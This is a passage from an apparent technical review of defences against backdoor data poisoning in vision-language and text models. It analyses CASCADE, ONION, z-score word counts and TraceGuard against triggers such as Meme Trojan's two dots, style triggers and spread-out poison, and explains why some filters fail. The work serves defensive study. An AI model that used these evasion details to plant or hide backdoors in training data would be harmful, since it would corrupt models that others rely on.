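The real reference groups were not ideal, because CASCADE chooses the pairs with the largest mismatch instead of a random sample of the poison. The paper acknowledges that this satisfies the assumption only approximately. In eight of the attacks, between 92% and 98% of the chosen pairs were poisoned. The paper gives no such figure for the clean-label attack, where the first stage would probably have the most trouble finding poison.

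A few clean references can cause many false alarms. Suppose eight of the 100 references are clean, their captions score like those of other clean pairs, and all the poisoned references score lower. With a tolerance of 5%, a clean pair stays only if at most four references score at least as high as it does. This happens five times out of nine, so CASCADE would remove about 44% of the clean pairs in the undecided group. Raising the tolerance to 10% would keep all of them, but under the guarantee, up to one poisoned pair in ten could then stay too (own derivation).

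The researchers tested reference groups in which up to 80% of the pairs were clean, and the AUC never fell below 0.87. But the AUC only measures how well CASCADE ranks the pairs, so a fixed tolerance could still remove far too many pairs.

The problem is worse if the dataset contains no poison. CASCADE still selects 100 pairs as likely poisoned, but these would be clean pairs with unusually poor captions. If their captions were otherwise like those of the undecided pairs, CASCADE would remove about 95% of the undecided group at a tolerance of 5% (own derivation). The actual share could differ, since poor captions may also differ from the undecided pairs' captions in other ways. The paper's tests did not include an unpoisoned dataset.

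A developer could guard against this by reading the 100 reference pairs before running the second stage. At 30 seconds each, the reading would take 50 minutes. If most of the pairs are unrelated pictures with captions about bananas, the dataset is probably poisoned. If the captions have nothing in common, the developer should not run the second stage.

### Two kinds of mismatch in memes

A caption normally describes its picture, but the text of a meme often doesn't. For example, "Love the way you smell today" doesn't mention the skunk in the picture, and a captioning network would predict quite different text. Many clean memes could therefore have low CLIP scores and high CASCADE consistency scores. None of the four studies tested memes, so the size of this problem is unknown.

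Meme Trojan poses a bigger difficulty because it doesn't create this kind of mismatch. It leaves each text on its original picture and adds two dots, so the picture and text fit about as well as before. A filter that measures only this fit would probably do little better than chance. CASCADE's second stage wouldn't help much either, because the attack picks memes at random and their texts have no common subject. The Facebook set also has only 85 poisoned memes, so a reference group of 100 would have to include at least 15 clean ones.

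In a hateful meme mislabelled "non-hateful", the picture and text match each other, but their combined meaning contradicts the label. A CLIP score compares only the image and text, so it would miss this mismatch. For the correctly labelled memes in Meme Trojan, the attack adds no mismatch between image and text or between content and label.

VDC could be adapted to check the label by having the model answer questions about what the meme's picture and text together imply and whom they target. The model would then itself be a hateful-meme detector, and judging hatefulness is probably harder than recognising a dog breed.

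If such a model classified 80% of both hateful and non-hateful memes correctly, it would flag about 26 of the 32 mislabelled poisoned memes in the Facebook set and 11 of the 53 correctly labelled ones. It would also flag 1,683 clean memes, assuming their labels are all correct. Removing everything flagged would discard a fifth of the clean data and leave about 49 poisoned memes, all labelled "non-hateful".

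Having people relabel the flagged memes might work better, as it would bring most of the benefit of relabelling the whole dataset but take 14 hours instead of 71. If they corrected all 26 wrong labels, about 31% of the memes with the trigger would be labelled hateful, close to the 38% in the whole dataset (own arithmetic).

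## Text-based triggers and filters that read one text at a time

The two dots that Meme Trojan adds to the text may not create a mismatch, but a filter could ignore the picture and label and look for anything out of place in the text. This works better the more conspicuous the trigger is. A rare word is the easiest to notice, followed by an added sentence, an unusual sentence structure or style, an ordinary word, and finally a punctuation mark. If the attacker draws the trigger into the picture, it may not appear in the dataset's text.

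### Perplexity

Most of these filters rely on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model reads the text token by token and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *m* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*m*) Σ ln *P*(*t*ᵢ) )

where *P*(*t*ᵢ) is the probability of the *i*-th token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, the same as if the model had to choose among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

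Harmless texts can have high perplexity, especially if they are short. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured the perplexity of 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Scores for texts of fewer than 25 tokens varied widely, mostly between 100 and 1,000, and longer texts scored lower. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined. Meme texts are usually short, so a fixed cut-off would probably flag many harmless ones.

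### ONION

ONION, a filter by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, partly avoids this problem by comparing each text with shortened versions of itself. It calculates the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole text, deletes one word at a time, and calculates the perplexity *p*ᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word *i* is

*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ

A high score means the text becomes much more predictable without the word. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, which the user sets using clean examples.

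For illustration, the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie", in which "cf" is the trigger, might have a perplexity of 600, falling to 90 without "cf" and rising to 620 without "really". The scores would then be 510 for "cf" and −20 for "really", so a threshold of 50 would remove only "cf". In a real example from the paper, ONION removed both the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen" from a film review.

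Qi and colleagues designed ONION to clean texts given to a model after training. In their tests, it lowered attack success by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean texts by about one point. On film reviews with BERT, an early language model, it cut the success of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 38%. The attack still worked whenever ONION left the trigger in place. ONION found 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of the words it removed from poisoned reviews were harmless. It also removed at least one word from 29% of the clean reviews. These mistaken removals do little harm when the filter only edits texts, but a developer who discarded every training example with a flagged word would lose 29% of the clean data.

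In a smaller experiment, Qi and colleagues used ONION to edit the training texts before training BERT. Attack success fell to 13% when the triggers were rare words and to 17% when they were common words. ONION could detect the common words because the attack inserted them at random places where they didn't fit. Attack success was still 97% when the trigger was an added sentence, because ONION deleted only some of its words and the rest still worked as a trigger.

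### Rare words, added sentences and style

Added sentences are among the oldest text triggers. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an early attack that inserted a sentence into 3% of the training texts and succeeded more than 99% of the time. Newer attacks rewrite the whole text in a particular style, so there is no separate word or sentence to remove.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) compares these kinds of trigger. The researchers set ONION's threshold using clean texts and counted the texts with at least one word scoring above it. The ranges in the table cover two datasets and two language models.

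| Text | Share that ONION flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1.5–3.0% |
| Rare word ("cf") | 78.5–83.0% |
| Added sentence | 8.0–10.0% |
| Informal style | 1.5–11.0% |
| Poetry | 0–6.5% |
| Shakespearean style | 0.5–6.5% |
| Particular sentence structure | 0–1.0% |
| Legal style | 0–0.5% |
| Biblical style | 0% |

ONION flagged text in several styles less often than clean text, so it is worse at finding those styles than picking texts at random. If the rates were the same for the Facebook memes and ONION flagged 2% of the clean ones, it would find about 68 of 85 poisoned memes if the trigger were a rare word, but only about eight if it were an added sentence. In both cases it would also flag about 168 clean memes (own arithmetic).

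A person would probably be better than ONION at spotting added sentences. A sentence about a 3D film in a customer complaint is obviously odd, but each word in it fits the words around it, so deleting any one word may not lower the perplexity. In a user study in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), people found added sentences easier to spot than triggers based on a text's topic. A biblical style is also easy to recognise, but an inspector may take it for a joke, especially in a meme.

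Measuring the perplexity of the whole text doesn't solve the problem. In the same study of style triggers, texts with the chosen sentence structure had an average perplexity of 10.75 on one dataset, compared with 19.12 for clean texts. This comparison somewhat favours the attack, because the same language model rewrote the texts and measured their perplexity, and models tend to assign low perplexity to their own writing. However, ONION also missed most of the rewritten texts when it used a different model.

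*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) reports a test of the simplest perplexity filter, which ranks all the training texts and discards those with the highest perplexity. The filter failed because the poisoned texts had a lower average perplexity than the clean ones under all three language models tested. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the attack appends the original instruction to each poisoned text. The trigger itself barely changed the perplexity, so a filter like ONION would have had little to detect either.

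Two other recent tests had similar results. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) used an emotional writing style as the trigger. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean texts, ONION did little better than random guessing. *TrapVLA* (2026) used fluent phrases as triggers in written instructions for a model that also takes camera images and controls a robot. With a threshold of zero, ONION removed part of the trigger from only 4 of 148 instructions and never removed a whole trigger. Lowering the threshold to −5 allowed ONION to detect 56.8% of the triggers, but it also altered 94.6% of the clean instructions.

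A trigger doesn't have to involve particular wording. In one version of the attack in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the backdoor activates when the input reaches a certain length. Such a text contains no suspicious word for an inspector or ONION to find.

### Ordinary words that fit the text

The original ONION tests showed that a common word inserted at a random place can still look odd. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by choosing a word that people already use and changing only the correct answers. They tested the attack mainly on image search, where a user supplies a picture and describes how the desired picture should differ. In one dataset of 18,000 training examples about clothes, they replaced the correct picture with one of Hello Kitty in all 1,532 examples that included the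 word "red". Hello Kitty then appeared among the first ten results in 97.8% of searches with unseen descriptions that contained "red".

The attacker doesn't need to add anything to a text when the model is in use, because ordinary users type the trigger themselves. ONION would be unlikely to flag "red" in a description of a dress. An inspector who read only the text would find nothing wrong, but one who also looked at the target picture would see that it showed Hello Kitty instead of a dress.

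Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a filter could find such examples by their CLIP similarity, following Yang and colleagues' threshold method. The distances for clean and poisoned examples largely overlapped, so no threshold separated them well. But this test paired the word "tank" with a target picture chosen to resemble a tank top, not the Hello Kitty picture from the main experiments. A related target hides the mismatch between text and picture that the filter relies on, so the filter might do much better against Hello Kitty. The paper shows the two distributions but doesn't give an AUC or a false positive rate.

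The attack with a related target is still plausible. In another dataset, where the trigger was "flower", a flower-like target worked about as well as Hello Kitty. An attacker who wants to promote one product would also have a reason to choose a related word.

Correct examples that contain the trigger word can weaken the attack. The second dataset had 116 training examples with "flower". When Zhang and colleagues poisoned all 116, the target appeared in the first five results 99.5% of the time. When they poisoned 70 and left 46 correct, the rate fell to 73.5%. When they left all 116 correct and added 70 poisoned copies of other examples, with the trigger word inserted, the rate was 56.6%. The last two tests both used 70 poisoned examples, so the additional correct examples may explain the lower rate, although inserting the word may also have made the copies less effective.

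### Meme Trojan's stealth scores

Wang and colleagues compared the two-dot trigger's effect on Facebook memes with the effect of TrojVQA's added word and image patch. They scored stealth by comparing each altered meme with its original.

| Measure | TrojVQA | Two-dot trigger |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, in decibels (higher means less change) | 50.5 | 62.3 |
| SSIM (1 means identical) | 0.9923 | 0.9990 |
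| LPIPS (0 means identical) | 0.0198 | 0.0031 |
| Change in perplexity | +64.9 | −81.8 |
| Additional grammar errors per text | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Sentence similarity (1 means identical) | 0.9396 | 0.9819 |

ONION is a poor match for this trigger because deleting the two dots would raise perplexity, by 81.8 on average. If ONION treated the dots as one word, their average suspicion score would be −81.8, and removing dots with that score would require an even lower threshold. ONION would then also delete every word whose removal raised perplexity by less than about 82, including many words that the text needs. By contrast, deleting the added word from TrojVQA's texts would lower perplexity by 64.9 on average, so ONION could flag it with a suitable threshold.

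The punctuation experiments by Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest why the dots have this effect. Removing only the last punctuation mark from Wikipedia texts raised their average perplexity from 169.3 to 279.5. Text is less predictable to a language model when it lacks final punctuation, as many memes do. Repetition also makes text more predictable. In another test, repeating the last token once lowered average perplexity from 412 to 235, so the second dot may contribute too.

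A few extreme texts can strongly affect these averages. In the Wikipedia experiment, the standard deviation was about six times the average. The Meme Trojan paper doesn't report how much the effect varied, so the dots could still raise the perplexity of some memes. But there is no general reason to expect a filter for unexpected text to catch the dots.

Almost 32% of the memes sampled by Wang and colleagues already contain dots. If the Facebook set has the same share and the dots appear in the text the filter reads, flagging every text with a dot would catch all 85 poisoned Facebook memes along with about 2,700 clean ones. Only 3% of the flagged memes would be poisoned (own arithmetic).

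The 32% includes full stops and ellipses, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many clean memes end in exactly two dots. There may be few, because they rejected one dot and three dots as too likely to activate the backdoor by accident. Searching for exactly two dots could therefore be much more precise. But a developer would have to think of that search, or find the pattern by counting how often each word and punctuation mark occurs with each label across the whole dataset.

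In the paper's table, the two-dot trigger adds an average of 0.91 grammar errors per text, slightly more than TrojVQA's 0.87, although the paper's text describes the two-dot trigger as better on this measure. An average of nearly one new error per text suggests that the grammar checker flagged the dots in most of the memes. A developer could run such a checker on the training texts and look at which kinds of error are common. A high total number of errors would not be good evidence of poison, because memes are full of slang and missing punctuation. Nobody appears to have tested a grammar checker as a filter for this attack.

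### Why the scores don't measure human detection

The picture scores show how similar two files are, not whether a person would notice the difference. PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

for pixel values between 0 and 255, where MSE is the average squared difference between the two pictures' pixels. Because it averages over the whole picture, a small trigger gets a high score even if it has strong contrast. In a grey picture of one million pixels, two dots of eight pixels each that differ from the background by 50 levels give a PSNR of about 62. Changing every pixel by 0.2 levels gives the same score (own arithmetic). A person who looked in the right place might see the dots, but nobody would see the change of 0.2 levels.

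SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and patterns in small areas of two pictures and averages the results. A small trigger leaves almost every area unchanged, so the score stays high. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the pictures and is meant to match human judgements of similarity more closely. Sentence similarity compares the embeddings of two texts. Adding two dots hardly changes what a sentence means, so the score is high whether or not a reader would notice them.

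All these measures also require the original meme. An inspector of a downloaded dataset doesn't have it and has to decide without it whether a meme looks suspicious, which makes small changes harder to find. But an inspector can notice the same odd ending in many memes, which none of the scores takes into account. To measure human detection, researchers would have to show people clean and poisoned memes and count the errors.

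### Triggers drawn into the picture

A training set can contain both text that annotators typed and text that recognition software read from the picture. If an attacker drew the two dots into the picture after annotators had typed the text, the typed text would be clean, so neither a person reading it nor a filter such as ONION could find the trigger.

Recognition errors can also hide the trigger. Wang and colleagues attribute the software's difficulty with punctuation to training data that contains too little of it. If the software misses the dots, neither the filter nor the classifier's text encoder receives them, but the image encoder still does. A text filter could then correctly find no trigger in the extracted text even though the meme contains one.

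The table compares three things a developer could inspect. It is our own reasoning, since no published test compares them for this attack.

| What the developer inspects | If the typed text contains the dots | If only the picture contains the dots |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | The dots are there to find | Nothing to find |
| Recognised text | The dots are there if the software reads them | The dots are there if the software reads them |
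| Difference between the two | Dots missing from the recognised text if the software fails to read them | Extra dots in the recognised text if the software reads them |

Comparing the two texts is most useful when only the picture contains the dots. Software that reads punctuation badly often leaves out a real full stop but should less often add dots that the annotators didn't type. Extra dots at the end of the recognised text are therefore more suspicious than missing ones. But some annotators may leave out punctuation, so these differences still need checking.

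A filter that flagged every difference would raise many more false alarms. Recognition software also reads website names and product logos, which Wang and colleagues found in 29 of 100 sampled MAMI memes, 10 of 100 from HarMeme and 2 of 100 from the Facebook set. They report that machine-read text often improved clean accuracy on HarMeme because the software found words the annotators had missed. A developer would have to limit the comparison to small differences, such as punctuation at the end, which again requires some idea of what the trigger looks like.

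The developer can use better text recognition software for inspection than for the finished classifier, because inspection happens only once and speed matters less. Using two programs could also help, since each might catch marks the other misses. Both could still fail to read stylised lettering, skewed text and handwriting, and they could read specks in a compressed picture as dots.

Another option is to delete all punctuation at the end of every text, both before training and when the classifier is in use. This would remove the text part of the two-dot trigger without anyone finding a poisoned meme, and it would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, but it would leave the dots in the picture. In a separate test on the Facebook set, a small image trigger alone succeeded 66% to 82% of the time across the six detectors, while a text trigger alone succeeded at least 96% of the time. The image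 trigger was based on an older patch attack, so the dots alone might work better or worse.

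## Experiments that search the whole dataset for shared patterns

A meme that ends in two dots looks ordinary on its own, but the classifier will learn the dots as a trigger only if they appear in many memes, most of them with the same label. A developer can therefore search for poison by counting patterns across the whole dataset.

### Words that predict a label

The simplest search counts how often each word occurs with each label. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, treat a backdoor as a spurious correlation, meaning that a simple feature predicts the label without having anything to do with the task. They measure this with a z-score:

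*z* = (*p̂* − *p*) / √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of examples that contain the word, *p̂* is the share of those examples with a given label, and *p* is that label's share of the whole dataset. If a word is unrelated to the label, its z-score is usually between −3 and 3.

About 62.4% of the Facebook memes are non-hateful. Suppose the exact string ".." appears only in the 85 poisoned memes, and all of them are labelled non-hateful. Then

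*z* = (1 − 0.624) / √( 0.624 × 0.376 / 85 ) ≈ 7.2

The probability that 85 memes picked at random would all be non-hateful is about 4 in a billion billion (own arithmetic). The score would be the same if all 85 labels were correct, so this method can also find clean-label poison, which label and caption checks miss.

The result depends on what the program counts as a word. If it treats every dot as the same symbol, the poisoned memes are mixed with about 2,700 others that contain full stops or ellipses. If those others have the usual mix of labels, about 63.5% of memes with dots are non-hateful, and the z-score is only about 1.2. A developer would therefore have to count one, two and three dots separately.

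The z-score also falls if text-recognition software misses some of the dots. It is 5.1 if the software reads them in only half of the poisoned memes. In HarMeme, where about 30 memes are poisoned and 73.8% are non-hateful, the z-score is 3.3 even if the software reads every dot (own arithmetic). Some ordinary words probably score that high too, because hateful and harmless memes use partly different vocabulary. The Facebook set should have fewer such words because its benign confounders include memes with the same text but opposite labels.

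### Tests of word counts on poisoned text

He et al. tested this idea on four text collections: film reviews, offensive posts, news articles, and pairs of questions and sentences. The collections had between 11,916 and 108,000 training examples, 20% of them poisoned. The filter removed examples that contained a word with an extreme z-score for their label. It did not need a provisional model or a set of verified examples.

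When the trigger was a group of rare words or an added sentence, the word counts found all the poisoned examples in every dataset. On film reviews, removing the examples with rare words reduced attack success from 100% to about 9%. A model trained on clean data misclassified the same share of those test reviews, so the backdoor was effectively gone. Triggers made of common words were no harder to find, and attack success fell from 99.1% to 9.2%. ONION, which checks one text at a time, left attack success above 94% in every main test.

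The share of clean examples lost was at most 3.6% for rare words but 24.6% for "I watched this movie", the sentence added to film reviews. The words in that sentence presumably also appeared in many clean reviews.

Word counts even found most texts whose trigger was a sentence structure. They missed only 0.5% to 1.2% of this poison in three collections, probably because the rewritten sentences often began with words such as "when" or "if". They missed 25.9% in news articles. Adding a second filter, based on z-scores for grammatical structures, reduced this to 7.2% but removed 32.1% of the clean articles. The attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time, because about 1,560 poisoned articles remained (own arithmetic).

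He and colleagues also tested the sentence-structure trigger at a poison rate of 1%, the same rate as in Meme Trojan. Word counts missed 17.1% of the poison in film reviews and 0.4% in question-sentence pairs, while removing about a fifth of the clean examples from each dataset. Activation clustering missed 99.3% of the poison in the question-sentence pairs.

Poison in the Facebook memes would still be harder to detect, because the z-score depends on the number of poisoned examples as well as their share. At a rate of 1%, the question-sentence pairs contain 1,000 poisoned examples. If two labels are equally common and a word appears in 1,000 examples, all with the same label, its z-score is about 32, compared with 7.2 for the two dots.

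He et al. removed only words whose z-scores were at least about 18 standard deviations from the average. If ordinary words in the Facebook set are unrelated to the labels, their z-scores would have a standard deviation of about 1, and this cut-off would miss the two dots, which would have to appear in about 540 memes to reach it. A developer with a small dataset could instead read the 50 highest-scoring words and punctuation marks, which would take 25 minutes at 30 seconds each (own arithmetic).

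Attackers can also use z-scores. The attack in *BITE* (2022) uses them to select the words it can most strongly associate with the target label, adding one trigger word at a time. A developer who removed only the word with the most extreme z-score might leave the others in place. He and colleagues did not test writing style as a trigger, and they expect defenders to need new features as attacks change.

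An attacker could also lower the z-score by leaving the trigger in examples with other labels, but this can weaken the backdoor, as it appeared to in the image-search attack by Zhang and colleagues.

### The argument behind TraceGuard

Word-label counts don't work for CLIP's training data, which has captions but no labels, and they can't find a trigger that is only in the picture. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that looks for shared patterns in both pictures and texts, based on an argument about how poisoned examples influence training.

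Let *J* measure how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. The attack succeeds if the poison raises *J* by at least κ. Li and colleagues approximate the increase as

Δ*J* = *R* + ε Σ *I*(*s*)

where ε is the poison rate, *I*(*s*) is the combined contribution of the poisoned examples that share pattern *s*, and *R* is everything the approximation leaves out. If *R* is too small to make the attack succeed on its own and there are *m* patterns, at least one of them must satisfy

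*I*(*s*) ≥ (κ − |*R*|) / (ε*m*)

This holds because the largest contribution can't be smaller than the average. For example, if κ − |*R*| is 0.5 and the poison rate is 1%, a single shared pattern must contribute at least 50. With eight patterns, the largest contribution could be as small as 6.25 (own arithmetic). Attackers can therefore spread their poison over several patterns so that each one needs less influence.

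A pattern's contribution depends on how many poisoned examples have it and whether those examples change the model in similar ways. Each example's gradient describes how training on it would adjust the model's parameters. For one layer of the network, the similarity between the gradients of examples *i* and *j* is

*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ = (*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ)(*δ*ᵢ · *δ*ⱼ)

where *h* is the representation that enters the layer and *δ* is the gradient at its output. Poisoned examples with the same target tend to have similar *δ* values. If their representations are similar too, their effects on the model add up instead of cancelling.

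This explains why effective poisoned examples need to have something in common, but it doesn't guarantee that a filter can detect what they share. TraceGuard cannot measure these gradients before training, so it uses indirect signs in embeddings from an existing CLIP model. Li and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether these signs separate poisoned from clean examples.

They tested this by weakening five attacks without changing the number of poisoned examples. As the attacks became weaker, the poisoned examples looked more like clean ones on TraceGuard's measures. But the researchers weakened four of the attacks by reducing the association between the trigger or source concept and the target. TraceGuard's measures are meant to detect traces of that association, so the result partly follows from how the researchers weakened the attacks.

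### Six measures of shared patterns

TraceGuard finds each example's ten nearest neighbours by picture and, separately, by text. Let *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ be the embeddings of example *i*'s picture and text, scaled so that their product measures similarity. TraceGuard then calculates six features:

1. Picture-to-text support is the average similarity between the example's text and the texts of its ten picture neighbours, *S*ₓ(*i*) = (1/10) Σ *y*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ. Low support is suspicious.
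2. Text-to-picture support is the average similarity between the example's picture and the pictures of its ten text neighbours, *S*ᵧ(*i*) = (1/10) Σ *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ. Low support is again suspicious.
3. The image-text support gap shows how much similarity is lost between the two kinds of input. If *ρ*ₓ is the average similarity between the example's picture and those of its picture neighbours, and *ρ*ᵧ is the equivalent for text, the gap is the larger of *ρ*ₓ − *S*ₓ and *ρ*ᵧ − *S*ᵧ.
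4. Neighbour disagreement compares two short walks through the dataset. One goes to a picture neighbour and then to one of that example's text neighbours, while the other takes these steps in reverse order. If *P*ₓ and *P*ᵧ contain the probabilities of each step, the score is the length of row *i* of *P*ₓ*P*ᵧ − *P*ᵧ*P*ₓ. It is high when the walks tend to end at different examples.
5. Text-span frequency is the share of the dataset that contains the most common text span found in the example.
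6. Text-span erasure gain is the largest increase in picture-to-text support from deleting one text span.

In a hypothetical example, a caption has an average similarity of 0.40 with the captions of its picture neighbours, and deleting one phrase raises the average to 0.55. The erasure gain is then at least 0.15. The phrase could be a trigger, but it could also be a harmless detail that the neighbouring captions don't mention.

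### Choosing what to remove

The six features use different scales, so TraceGuard ranks all examples by each feature. It then builds five rankings from these. The first combines the two support features, and the second uses neighbour disagreement alone. The third takes the higher of an example's ranks for erasure gain and span frequency, and the fourth does the same for erasure gain and support gap. The fifth uses each example's most suspicious rank on any feature.

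TraceGuard gives each example one point for every ranking that places it among the most suspicious 10%, for a maximum of five. It then works in three steps:

1. It chooses the ranking whose top examples have the most points and finds a provisional cut-off, selecting between 1% and 70% of the dataset.
2. It looks for text spans that are common among the selected examples but rare in the whole dataset, and builds an alternative set from every example that contains them. If there are no such spans, it looks for a sharp drop in the feature values after a small group of top-ranked examples.
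3. It compares the average points inside and outside each alternative set. It removes the set with the largest difference, or the provisional set if no alternative qualifies.

TraceGuard chooses the provisional cut-off that maximises *p*(*c* − 2), where *p* is the selected share of the dataset and *c* is the difference in average points between selected and unselected examples. This difference must be at least 1. If *c* is 3.5 for the top 2%, 3.0 for the top 5% and 2.3 for the top 10%, then *p*(*c* − 2) is 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03, so TraceGuard provisionally selects the top 5% (own example).

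The second step is often crucial. When the trigger was an ordinary word, the provisional set contained only 25.6% of the poison, but the final set contained all of it. Against an attack called MP-Nav, the second step raised recall from 5.0% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%. Removing more examples from the original ranking could not have lowered the false positive rate.

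TraceGuard does not train a provisional model. With six Nvidia H100 processors, extracting and scoring the embeddings took 13 to 32 minutes for datasets of about 100,000 examples, and selecting examples took another 16 to 22 minutes.

### Comparison on 19 attack configurations

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with three other filters on 19 attack configurations that covered CLIP training, image search, and language models that accept pictures. Some attacks used visible patches, while others kept every picture and text plausible.

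| Filter | Mean poison recall | Mean false positive rate | Configurations with at least 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% | 19 |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% | 4 |
| CLIP score | 36.5% | 4.6% | 6 |
| Local outliers | 7.4% | 3.8% | 0 |

The CLIP-score filter's recall was above 93% in six configurations but below 27% in the other 13, a split the averages don't show. This simple filter did almost as well as TraceGuard when captions clearly didn't match their pictures. VDC, which asks a model questions about each picture, did poorly when the text was plausible. It also flagged about 31% of the clean pairs in most tests on CC3M.

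The next table covers five configurations in which text carries the trigger or the attacker's message. MM-Poison is the caption-swapping attack that Yang and colleagues used to make sheep captions return aeroplane pictures. Each filter's column gives its recall followed by its false positive rate.

| Attack | Role of the text | CLIP score | VDC | TraceGuard | Attack success before and after TraceGuard |
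|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | An ordinary word is the trigger | 9.1% / 4.8% | 74.7% / 65.5% | 100% / 5.3% | 34.4% → 1.6% |
| MM-Poison | Captions name the wrong subject | 99.7% / 4.7% | 99.2% / 10.1% | 99.5% / 4.7% | Fell by 19.8 points |
| ToxicTextCLIP | The attack alters only text | 93.7% / 4.1% | 93.8% / 31.1% | 91.3% / 4.1% | 93.1% → 94.0% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | A subject in the picture triggers a phrase | 7.9% / 4.9% | 14.8% / 10.0% | 100% / 0% | 68.3% → 0% |
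| TokenSwap | Text misdescribes concepts or relations | 6.3% / 3.9% | 18.9% / 15.8% | 92.1% / 7.9% | 82.5% → 39.2% |

Of the five attacks, Text-Guided Backdoor (Zhang and colleagues) is the closest to a small text trigger. But the reported percentages imply that about 5% of this dataset was poisoned (my calculation), five times the rate in Meme Trojan.

After retraining on the data that TraceGuard kept, attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations and at most 10% in 17. The 17 include two attacks that succeeded only 0.02% and 4.4% of the time without a defence.

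TraceGuard reduced the success rate of BadCLIP++, an attack with an optimised visual trigger, from 88.7% to 4.2%. Removing the same number of examples at random left the rate at 88.8%, so the choice of examples mattered more than the reduction in data.

Li and colleagues also tested simpler versions of TraceGuard in five configurations. Attack success was between 59% and 100% when they always removed 5% of the data, and between 24% and 100% when they averaged the six rankings. With the complete method, it was at most 3.2%. Without the two text-span features, attack success for Text-Guided Backdoor was 49.6%.

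### When 91% recall is not enough

TraceGuard found 91.3% of the poisoned examples in ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack worked as well as before. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 900 poisoned examples, which would mean TraceGuard missed 78 (own calculation).

Li and colleagues ran a separate test to find out why the attack survived. The attack still succeeded 79.0% of the time when they removed only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had found, compared with 1.6% when they removed all the poisoned examples. The examples TraceGuard missed were therefore enough to keep the backdoor working.

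The CLIP score found 93.7% of the same poison, which would leave 57 examples, and reduced attack success by 46 points. The difference of 21 poisoned examples may have had a large effect, although the two filters also removed different clean examples. Attack success can vary considerably between experiments. For TokenSwap, it was 39.2% after filtering in the main comparison but 6.3% in a later one.

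### Conflicting results for local-outlier detection

The local-outlier filter in this comparison is the one Huang and colleagues developed for CLIP. It flagged 4.8% of the pairs with a patch and 4.95% of the clean ones, so it did no better than picking pairs at random. In their own experiments, Huang and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.999 for a patch with ResNet-50 and 0.953 with ViT-B/16.

The poison rate is unlikely to explain this difference. The percentages reported by Li and colleagues imply 500 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 100,000, or 0.5% (own arithmetic). Huang and colleagues found almost perfect detection at poison rates of both 0.1% and 1%.

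A more likely explanation is the source of the embeddings. Huang and colleagues took them from a model trained on the suspect data, whereas a public encoder hasn't learned the trigger. Such an encoder would probably place a picture with a small patch close to the same picture without the patch, so its neighborhood in the embedding space would look normal.

Li and colleagues assume that a defender filters the data before training the model, and TraceGuard uses a public encoder. They say they used official implementations and recommended settings where available, but their appendix does not specify the encoder or cut-off for the local-outlier filter, so this explanation cannot be confirmed. If they trained a provisional model, 100,000 pairs may have been too few for it to learn the trigger as well as the model trained on 2.3 million pairs.

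DAO, one of Huang and colleagues' detectors, did much better in the CASCADE experiments, but this is not fully independent support. The AUCs for the patch and the blended-in picture are identical to those Huang and colleagues published for ViT-B/16, so the CASCADE researchers may have copied them.

Li and colleagues' figures for the CLIP score are also inconsistent. In the main comparison, it detected 97.7% of the poison in the BadCLIP attack with a false positive rate of 3.6%, but in their test of weaker and stronger attacks, it detected only 2% with a false positive rate of 5%. The two tests may have used different versions of the attack, but the discrepancy is another reason to be cautious about the results for competing filters.

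The 4.8% recall is therefore weak evidence that local-outlier detection fails when a provisional model has learned the trigger. It does suggest that developers can't get similar results by using a public encoder instead of training that model.

### TraceGuard's stress tests

TraceGuard's results depend heavily on the encoder. The main comparison used the CLIP model ViT-B/32. Li and colleagues repeated all 19 detection tests with four other encoders and the same settings. We calculated the averages in the table from their results.

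| Encoder | Mean poison recall | Recall, Text-Guided Backdoor | Recall, BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 100% | 1.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 16.9% | 61.7% |
| SigLIP Base | 28.1% | 4.7% | 10.3% |

The 98.4% figure therefore describes TraceGuard with one encoder. The settings may happen to suit that encoder, and a developer with unlabelled data could not tell which encoder works best against an unknown attack.

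The results also changed with the poison rate. In a separate test with BadCLIP++, TraceGuard found none of the poison at any of the four nonzero rates below 5%, although it removed 10% of each dataset. Yet it found all the poison in the main comparison, where the percentages imply that only 0.3% of the dataset was poisoned (own arithmetic). The rate test used new samples of clean and poisoned examples, so the surrounding clean data may matter as much as the number of poisoned examples.

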